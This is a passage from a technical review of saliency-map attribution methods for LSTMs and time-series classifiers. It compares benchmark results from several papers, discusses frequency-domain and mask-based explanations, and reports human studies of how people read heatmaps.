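The regression ignores word order, but the LSTM can use it. The LSTM classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly and the regression 83.2%, and some of the difference may come from phrases where order matters. Arras and colleagues reject the comparison because a faithful map should differ from the regression's weights in exactly those phrases.

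Murdoch and colleagues make a stronger argument with phrases such as "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment from the whole review, according to human labels. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

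The right score for "favorite" depends on what the method measures. Contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase would contribute without its surrounding words, so its scores should match the labels people gave the phrase on its own. Occlusion measures the phrase's effect in this particular sentence. If "used to be" turns later praise into a complaint, removing "favorite" could make the sentence less negative, so a negative occlusion score would be correct.

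### Four LSTMs built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Yiding Hao set every weight by hand, so that nobody has to guess how the network reaches its answer. The networks solve three tasks perfectly:

- In the counting task, the network decides whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s.
- In the subsequence task, it decides whether a string of four letters contains *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, *c* before *d* or *d* before *c*, with any letters in between.
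- In the bracket task, it predicts which closing bracket must come next.

Hao built two networks for the subsequence task that give the same answer for every string. One keeps running counts in its cell state. The other works like a finite-state machine, clearing its memory at every letter and passing its current state on through $h_t$.

For each method, Hao removed the letter with the highest score, computed a new map and repeated this until the string no longer contained any of the four pairs. The table shows the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

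| Method | Network with counts | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients are nearly ideal for the network with counts and almost useless for the network with states. Both networks have the same task, strings and answers, so the difference comes from how they compute. Someone with a trained LSTM doesn't know which of the two networks it resembles, so they can't use this difference to choose a method.

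In the network with states, relevance propagation and every gradient method except integrated gradients marked only the last letter. Occlusion also failed, because covering a letter with zeros reset the network to its starting state. The score then changed only if the letters after the gap would have received a different answer on their own. The bracket network's units were so saturated that every gradient method returned zero at every position, but relevance propagation found the matching bracket.

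Relevance propagation worked poorly on the counting task. The counter returns to zero after "aabb", so if another *b* follows, the old memory contributes nothing to the new total. The last letter then gets all the relevance and the first four get none. Hao made the gates less saturated, which left the counter slightly off zero. The affected stretches were blank in 22% of test strings with the gates at 0.999, and in nearly all of them with the gates even closer to 1.

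Some of these failures depend on choices in the test. The plain gradient is zero throughout the counting task because Hao adds the derivatives for *a* and *b*, which are equal and opposite. Taking their norm would have avoided this. For "aacb", Hao expects a map to mark both *a*s and the *b*, but occlusion scores each *a* as zero. This correctly reflects the effect of removing one *a*, since the other is enough.

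Setting the weights by hand also makes it easy to build extreme behaviour that a trained LSTM is unlikely to have, such as clearing its whole memory at every step or holding its gates so close to 1. The tests show that a method can fail on an LSTM that works perfectly, but not how often it fails in practice.

### Spliced documents and distant subjects

Poerner and colleagues used trained networks and controlled the texts instead. They shuffled the sentences of many documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each hybrid text. A method scores a hit if its highest-ranked word comes from a document whose true label is the predicted class.

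In their second test, a network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural from the words before it. In "the link provided by the editor above", the answer depends on the subject, "link". When the network predicts correctly, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest.

The table gives the share of hits for hybrids made from Yelp reviews or newsgroup posts. The convolutional network is included for comparison on the same newsgroup posts.

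| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Verb's subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, 1 word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, 7 words | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
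| Substring model | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The norm of the gradient found the right part of a newsgroup hybrid 79% of the time for the convolutional network, but for the LSTM it was hardly better than picking a word at random. On the verb task, the gradient norm was slightly worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, which is the subject 66% of the time. Integrated gradients barely improved on gradient times input for the LSTM's newsgroup hybrids. Poerner and colleagues had expected a larger gain because they thought saturation was the problem. They suggest that averaging over more points might have helped.

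The best window width for occlusion depends on the task. As in the five-step memory, a wide window catches evidence that several nearby words share, which suits tasks about topics, but it blurs the effect of a single word, such as the subject of a verb.

Poerner and colleagues' own method, the substring model, runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words and fits a linear model to the results. It did best on the newsgroup hybrids but poorly on verbs, because a short snippet can't contain a distant subject and all the words between it and the verb.

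The right answers in these tests are only approximate. A positive review may contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, though it isn't a noun. A faithful method loses points whenever the network relies on such a clue. Poerner and colleagues argue that the comparison between methods is still valid. This is true only if the errors affect all methods about equally, which seems a reasonable assumption for the large gaps in the table but not for differences of two or three points.

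### When the LSTM is a language model

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, repeated the verb test on much larger networks, including a three-layer LSTM. A language model's choice of verb depends on meaning as well as number, so they replaced the last layer with a small classifier that predicts only "singular" or "plural". In further tests, a similar classifier predicts whether the next pronoun will be masculine or feminine. A method passes if the noun it scores highest agrees with the right answer when the prediction is correct, or does not agree with it when the prediction is wrong.

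| Method, on the LSTM | Verbs, newspaper text | Verbs, constructed | Pronouns, documents | Pronouns, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| *SmoothGrad* | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |

Random scores would pass about half the time, and gradient times input passed less often than that on all four datasets. Averaging over noisy copies made a large difference, although it could not change the ranking in the five-step memory because the gates there were fixed. In a real LSTM, the noise also changes the gates, which changes the relative sizes and even the signs of the derivatives.

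On the pronouns in documents, where the relevant noun may be hundreds of words back, the LSTM's best score was 0.799 and a transformer's was 0.956, although the two networks predicted about equally well on this dataset. Ding and Koehn suspect that the gradient fades in the LSTM.

They also tested whether maps stay the same when they should, for example when "woman" replaces "nun" and the grammar doesn't change. On the constructed verb sentences that the LSTM got right, integrated gradients for the original and altered inputs had a correlation of 0.736, compared with 0.481 for *SmoothGrad*. *SmoothGrad* had passed the earlier test more often on the same dataset, so a method can pick the right noun and still give unstable scores to the rest of the sentence.

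Another test compares the LSTM with a copy that has one layer fewer and is trained to reproduce its predictions. The correlations between the two networks' maps were lower, at 0.548 for integrated gradients and 0.242 for SmoothGrad on newspaper text. Ding and Koehn take low values as a sign that the maps are unfaithful. This assumes that the two networks compute their predictions in similar ways, but Hao's two subsequence networks give the same output for every string and compute it differently. The smaller copy may likewise rely on other positions, in which case the maps should differ.

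### Why the rankings disagree

Gradient times input is almost perfect on arithmetic, mediocre on film reviews and worse than chance on the large language model. Much of this difference comes from the arithmetic task, where the correct output is a plain sum or difference. That output is linear in the input, so its gradient stays the same from the actual input to zero. A three-layer language model need not be so nearly linear. The verb tests also differ in their criteria for success and in network size. Poerner and colleagues required the top word to be the subject itself and used an LSTM with only 50 hidden units. Ding and Koehn compared groups of nouns, and they warn against applying results from small networks to large ones.

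Relevance propagation has the most consistent record on trained LSTMs, but Ancona and colleagues found that it did worse than occlusion and gradient times input when they deleted words from film reviews. They had propagated relevance through the gates as in ordinary backpropagation. In the addition task, the share of relevance on the right positions ranged from 18% to nearly 100% depending only on the rule for gates, so two studies can use the name "relevance propagation" for methods that behave quite differently.

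The readout also matters. The verb network uses only the last state, so a ranking of gradient methods on it may not hold for a network that pools its states, even on the same sentences. None of these text studies changes the readout while keeping everything else fixed.

### The right time and the right feature

Sensor data makes the task harder because a map has to identify the right measurement as well as the right moment. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail and colleagues extended their noise experiments to test both. Each sequence has 50 time steps and 50 features. The informative values form a block that is large or small, fixed or moving, or confined to a few features or a few time steps. Combining ten such designs with seven kinds of background signal gives 70 datasets.

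They applied gradient methods, occlusion and related methods, and a method that averages over different orders of adding features. The networks included a plain LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a convolutional network for sequences and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

They then replaced the values that each method ranked highest and measured how far accuracy fell. For the LSTM, no method was clearly better than a random ranking. Across all the networks, the methods tended to find the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps, including those that held only noise.

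Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. For gradients in an LSTM, the way the input enters the network gives a partial explanation. The derivative at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = W_i^{\top}\delta^i_t + W_f^{\top}\delta^f_t + W_o^{\top}\delta^o_t + W_g^{\top}\delta^g_t$$

where each $\delta$ is the derivative of the score with respect to what goes into one of the gates, or into the candidate value, at that position. The $\delta$ vectors change over time, but the $W$ matrices do not. If the informative block moves from one sequence to the next, every feature is informative in some of them, so the network needs substantial weights for all of them. At a time step with large $\delta$ values, the gradient can then be large for every feature. This explanation does not work for a block that stays in place, because there the network could learn small weights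 for the other features.

The problem also appeared in convolutional networks that read the data as a sequence. The maps did separate informative features from noise when an ordinary convolutional network received the whole block of data as if it were an image, and when a sequence network received a single feature. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the problem occurs when time and features are both present and the network treats them differently.

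Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, raised the precision of gradient maps from 0.328 to 0.381 for a fixed block and from 0.229 to 0.326 for a moving one. These figures are for the convolutional sequence network, so they don't show how much the method would improve an LSTM's maps. The method needs up to 2,551 maps for one sequence of this size: the original, one for each time step, and one for each feature at each time step.

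### Masks that delete and masks that keep

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) also uses a learned mask, with a separate value $m_{t,i}$ for each feature $i$ at each time $t$. It replaces masked values in a way that takes the order of the readings into account.

They also changed the aim from finding a small deletion that lowers the score, as the mask for heartbeats did, to finding the largest deletion that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. This is called the preservation game. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* builds on their method and also learns the replacement values instead of fixing them in advance.

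Deletion and preservation masks give different answers when evidence is repeated. In the five-step memory with the input (3, 0, 0, 3, 0), a deletion mask has to cover both 3s to lower the score much. A preservation mask can cover the first 3 and keep the second, since the score is still 0.991, so it would mark only one of the two positions. That correctly shows what is enough for the prediction, but a known-answer test that counts both positions as informative would record a miss.

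How much the mask keeps also matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar tune the mask's size separately for each example. This suits data where the amount of evidence varies, but the number of marked positions then depends partly on the tuning.

### Retraining after deletion

Deletion tests are popular because they work on real data, where nobody knows the right positions. The usual objection, which also applies to occlusion's replacement values, is that accuracy may fall because the altered input is unnatural and not because the deleted part mattered. Poerner and colleagues raise this objection, and their verb test gives it some support. For the LSTM, deleting words found the subject 79% of the time, while replacing them with zeros, which leaves the word order intact, found the subject 86% of the time.

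Some tests avoid creating unnatural inputs. Every string of letters is valid in Hao's subsequence task, so deleting letters cannot produce an unnatural one. Ismail and colleagues replaced marked values with new draws from the background signal, which they knew because they had generated it. Even so, they found that a steep fall in accuracy was a poor guide to correctness, because in most cases the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall for the informative values.

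Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution in 2019. They delete the marked inputs from the data and train the network again, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unlike its training data. If the new network still does badly, the deleted inputs held information that the rest of the data could not replace.

However, that is a fact about the data and not necessarily about the original network. Suppose two positions each reveal the class perfectly and the network uses only the first. A faithful map marks only the first position. If that position is deleted, the original network can only guess, but a retrained network learns to use the second position and is always right, so the faithful map looks worthless by the retraining test.

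Retraining can also give misleading results if the new network learns the class from where words were deleted. This can happen when a method deletes early words from positive reviews and late words from negative ones.

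## Why is a map over a sequence harder to read than one over an image?

A program can score a map in a known-answer test because someone has already marked the right positions. A doctor without those marks has to recognise what the map highlights and decide whether a network could sensibly have relied on it. How easy that is depends on the data as well as the method.

### What the viewer recognises

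A saliency map marks only locations, so the viewer has to recognise what is there. In a photograph, anyone can see that the map has marked a dog's face, or that it has marked a patch of carpet instead and something needs explaining. Most viewers can't recognise anything comparable in a marked stretch of a heartbeat recording or DNA sequence.

The difficulty of reading these maps matters most when saliency methods disagree. Löffler (2022) applied nine methods to convolutional networks that classify time series, and found that the maps were less intuitive than those for images or text and often conflicted. With a photograph, a viewer can at least argue about which of two conflicting maps is more plausible.

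Maps over recordings from several sensors are also harder to read because neighbouring channels need not be related, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together in both directions. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) points out that swapping two rows or two columns of an image can change its meaning, but in a multichannel series only the order of the time steps matters. A marked patch across channels 2, 3 and 4 could therefore break into pieces if someone listed the channels alphabetically. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* warns that such maps also quickly become daunting for long sequences.

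Readers recognise every word that a map over text marks, but a word's effect depends on its place and its neighbours. "The ending was funny, not sad" and "the ending was sad, not funny" contain the same words. If a map marks "funny", "not" and "sad" in both, it doesn't show which word "not" negates. Readers work that out from their own knowledge of English, and may wrongly assume that the network has learned the same grammar.

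### Patterns without a position

Some evidence has no single position for a map to mark, however well the reader knows the data. Suppose a network detects an irregular heart rhythm. In one recording the beats come 0.8 seconds apart, and in another the gaps are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.7 seconds. Every beat in the second recording may look normal on its own. A map can mark all the spikes or all the gaps, but neither shows that the rhythm is irregular. Occlusion could even mislead, because covering one spike in the regular recording leaves a 1.6-second gap and makes the rhythm irregular.

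Duration is also hard to read from a map. Doctors use the width of the main spike to recognise a premature ventricular contraction, but van der Westhuizen and Lasenby could not establish whether their LSTM did. A map that marks the whole spike looks the same whether the network used its width, height or steepness. One could test the width directly by stretching the spike without changing its height and rerunning the network.

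A trend is even harder to read from a map because it involves every reading. For example, a network's score might be the slope of the best-fitting line through five readings, $\frac{1}{10}\sum_t (t-3)\,x_t$. The table shows each reading's share of the slope for a rising series, before and after adding 10 to every reading.

| Reading | Share of the slope | Reading plus 10 | Share of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
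| 1 | −0.2 | 11 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 12 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 15 | 3.0 |

The slope is 1 in both cases, and both sets of shares add up to 1, but the two maps look different. The plain gradient is the same for both series. Its size is greatest at the two ends and zero in the middle, whether the series rises, falls or stays flat. None of these maps is wrong, but no reader would see a trend in any of them.

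An absence, such as a missing P wave, is also hard to show on a map. *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (2023) draws a coloured trace for the patterns that a series contains and, beside it, the typical shape of the most important pattern that the series lacks. This is possible because its classifier keeps an explicit list of patterns, which an LSTM does not.

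Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, tested saliency methods on LSTMs and convolutional networks using synthetic series. The class depended either on a stretch of time or on a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency or trend. Integrated gradients and three other methods failed systematically when the class depended on a property of the whole series. In a longer version, Schröder and colleagues add a real maintenance dataset and name integrated gradients and input-cell attention among the candidates for redesign.

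### Attribution by frequency

If the evidence is a frequency, one remedy is to draw the map over frequencies. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without retraining the network. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites $N$ readings as a sum of waves, where wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the sequence and has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$. The method places the inverse transform in front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network takes the list of waves as input. The original network still receives the original readings, so its answer does not change.

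An attribution method can then carry its relevance one layer further back. If reading $x_n$ has relevance $R_n$, wave $k$ receives

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_n \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

(The published formula has a minus sign before the phase and omits the scaling, but this version follows from the paper's definition of the transform.) The total relevance of the waves equals the total relevance of the readings.

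For example, suppose a series has four readings, 1, −1, 1, −1, and the network's score is $(x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/4$, which equals 1. Each reading contributes 0.25, so the map over time is flat. The formula assigns the whole score to the wave that changes sign at every reading, which is the pattern this network detects.

Vielhaben and colleagues first tried the method on sums of waves with 2,560 readings, where a small feedforward network identified which of four frequencies were present, with 99.9% accuracy. Relevance propagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input all scored 0.94, where 1 means that all positive relevance falls on the informative frequencies. The plain gradient scored 0.51. It leaves out the amplitudes, so it can mark a frequency that is absent from the signal but would affect the network's output if it were present.

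They also planted a shortcut in recordings of spoken digits by adding noise only to the zeros. The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. In the map over time, the only hint of the shortcut was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the map over frequency, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the added noise was.

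For a normal heartbeat, Vielhaben and colleagues found that the map over time highlighted the main spike, as a cardiologist would hope. The map over frequency gave much of the relevance to wave 0, which is the mean of the whole trace, and the mean ranked highest in 44.3% of test beats. They conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. That may be too harsh, because the beats had been padded to a fixed length of 1.5 seconds, so the mean could partly reflect how long a beat lasted, which has medical meaning. Adding a constant to the whole trace would show how strongly the network depends on the mean, though not why.

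A map over frequencies loses the timing. The usual compromise is to cut the signal into windows and transform each one, which gives a map over time and frequency. But short windows blur the frequencies. In the test with summed waves, the score for relevance propagation fell from 0.94 to 0.80 with windows half the length of the signal, and to 0.36 with windows a tenth of its length.

*Explanation Space* (2024) argues that the extra layer is needlessly complicated, works only with relevance propagation and is hard to adapt to other representations. The objection about relevance propagation seems overstated, since Vielhaben and colleagues also used their layer with gradients and integrated gradients.

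In the newest successor, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) learn a mask that keeps a small, smooth part of the time-frequency map while preserving the network's prediction. They penalise masks that keep regions with almost no signal. They tested the method on telephone keypad tones, where each of the 12 keys is a pair of frequencies, played at one of ten moments among up to four irrelevant tones. On average, 97.0% of the two highest-ranked cells were correct, compared with 93.3% for an earlier method that averages over 10,000 random masks and 83.6% for relevance propagation.

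On real recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best on every measure. The random masks did very well on the insertion test, which starts with an empty signal and adds back the highest-ranked parts. In the sleep data they raised the average probability of the true class to 0.95, although the network classified only 80% of recordings correctly. Frehr and colleagues take this as a warning about the test. A ranking can evidently score highly by selecting parts that push the network towards the right answer, even when it misclassified the full recording.

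Both groups used feedforward and convolutional networks. The extra layer would also work in front of an LSTM, but it does not prevent vanishing saliency. The formula adds up the relevance of individual readings, so if the early ones have almost none, the map over frequencies mainly describes the waves at the end of the sequence.

### Folding a digit back into a square

Handwritten digits make it possible to separate the effect of display from that of the method. The LSTM reads a digit as a sequence of 784 pixels, but the finished map can be arranged into 28 rows of 28, which makes it easier to read without changing its values.

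Folding the strip back into rows of 28 pixels makes the map much easier to read. On the strip, a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall becomes 20 short marks, one every 28 positions. If the stroke slants to the left by one pixel per row, as in a 7, the marks come every 27 positions. No one would recognize the first pattern as a 1 or the second as part of a 7, but in the folded image both appear as lines.

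When van der Westhuizen and Lasenby folded their maps of digits back into images, the occlusion maps became readable but the derivative maps did not. The network, digits and display were the same, so the difference must come from the method. A heartbeat can't be folded into a picture, so anyone reading its map has to cope with both the sequence layout and the limitations of the method.

A readable occlusion map is not necessarily more faithful, because the replacement value alone can make a digit's outline appear. Gradient times input could show an outline for a similar reason, but this does not apply to the plain derivative.

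The LSTM may also be partly responsible for the unreadable derivatives. Training a convolutional network on the same digits and folding its derivative map would test this. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* suggests that recurrence is not the only possible cause. It gave several kinds of network digits as multichannel series, with one side of the picture as time. The saliency maps were also poor, even though the networks were accurate.

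Knowledge of the picture also helped in making the maps. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried covering a square of 5 × 5 pixels, which on the strip means five runs of five positions, each starting 28 positions after the last. The square gave a better-shaped map than a plain run of five pixels when the replacement value was 0.5, but a worse one when it was zero. A single window covering the square would span 117 positions and hide 92 other pixels. Choosing the square required knowing that the strip was a picture 28 pixels wide. One could arrange a long heart recording similarly, with one beat per row, but only after finding the beats.

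### Two networks on the same video clips

A network that relies on more of its input will also have a less selective map. *Interpreting Video Features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) compares a convolutional network that treats time as a third dimension, alongside height and width, with a convolutional LSTM that reads the frames in order and keeps its memory as a grid, which preserves the layout of each frame.

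They gave both networks the same frames and learned a mask over time for each clip. Where the mask is fully on, it replaces a frame with the one before it, which freezes the motion. As with the heartbeat masks, they optimised each mask to be short and continuous and to lower the class score.

The clips came from two collections, Something-Something and KTH. Something-Something has 174 action classes, such as moving an object from left to right, and KTH has six, such as running and clapping. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

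| | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, F1 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Something-Something, frames masked out of 16 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| KTH, F1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| KTH, frames masked out of 32 | 10.6 | 15.2 |

The recurrent network's masks were longer than the convolutional network's, by about 60% on Something-Something and 43% on KTH. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each network passes to its classifier. The convolutional network compresses the clip into a short summary first, so a brief disturbance can destroy an important part of it. The recurrent network passes on its states for all the frames, so the mask has to disturb more frames.

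The Something-Something comparison used masks from 11 classes on which the two networks were considered similar, but the recurrent network was still worse on all 11 and had about a tenth as many weights. KTH is the better comparison because the two networks were almost equally accurate there. The difference in mask length may be larger than measured, since the recurrent network's masks were often too short to bring its score down fully. A reader learns little from a mask over 10 of 16 frames except that most of the clip mattered.

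A map can miss the order of events. A clip of a cup moving from left to right, played backwards, shows it moving from right to left, so a map could mark the same frames for both classes. Playing every clip backwards showed that the same networks depended on order. On Something-Something, F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.09 for the convolutional network and from 0.23 to 0.05 for the recurrent one. On KTH, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action, F1 fell by only 0.06 for each network.

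Mänttäri and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to make maps within each frame. On KTH, the convolutional network's map had 1.1 separate patches per frame on average and the recurrent network's had 32.6. This difference may come mostly from the maps' resolution rather than from how scattered the evidence was. Judging by the strides of the layers, the recurrent network's grid was about four times finer in each direction, and the convolutional network's was too coarse to fit 32 separate patches.

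### Readable image maps can mislead too

An image map that is easy to read can still mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new maps after each step. Some maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, still drew recognisable outlines of the object after all the weights had been randomised. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, drew similar outlines. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Mänttäri and colleagues mention the Grad-CAM result when they explain their choice of method.

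A viewer who recognizes the outline of a bird in a map will naturally believe that the network relied on the bird, even when the map contains no information about the network.

Later work has questioned how much the scrambling test proves. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task influences the result, so some failures may be due to the task rather than the method. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that units with strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep their influence when only the layers above are random, so a correct map should stay partly the same. They also found that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. The test is best used to identify methods that may be unreliable, since passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

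Saliency maps for an LSTM would need the same caution. Gradient times input favours tall waves, so even with scrambled weights its map of a heartbeat could mark the main spike and look medically sensible. Plain gradient maps could also look alike before and after scrambling, even when both are correct. With random weights the forget gates are often near 0.5, so the gradient is concentrated at the end of the sequence, and the trained network's gradient may also fade towards earlier time steps.

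### How people do with a correct map

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how people read heatmaps separately from the method that produces them. They gave 200 people random-looking curves of 200 points, each with a small hidden peak or valley. A simulated AI labelled a curve class A if it contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. A heatmap showed where to look but not which of the two was there. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

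Baer and colleagues drew the experiment's heatmaps themselves, without using a network or an attribution method. This let them set how much of the highlighted region overlapped the true one.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

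Guessing would give 50%, so correct maps helped, but unevenly. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. Across the whole experiment, when asked what the AI relied on, 23 people described only the heatmap's colours and not the curve beneath them, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, but at 70% the benefit had largely disappeared. Methods have often fallen well short of this demanding standard in known-answer tests on trained LSTMs, although those tests measure correctness differently.

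Baer and colleagues did not include photographs, so their experiment does not show that sequences are harder to read than images. They also chose curves that meant nothing to the participants, whereas a cardiologist reading a heartbeat would bring much more knowledge. Studies with experts are small so far. *Evaluating explainability of time series models* tested explanations with 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites, and its main result is about which measures to use in such a study.

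Studies of image maps are not very encouraging either. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps from relevance propagation helped people notice some of the features that a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images. Baer and colleagues describe another study in which people often classified images successfully even when the heatmap was badly placed, presumably because they could recognise the object without it. Image maps may therefore seem readable partly because the images themselves are easy to recognise.

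For time series, a coloured trace may not be the best thing to show. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a comparison in which users preferred the most similar training examples. But preference is a poor guide to understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the group with the least accurate heatmaps predicted the AI's answers barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how it worked.
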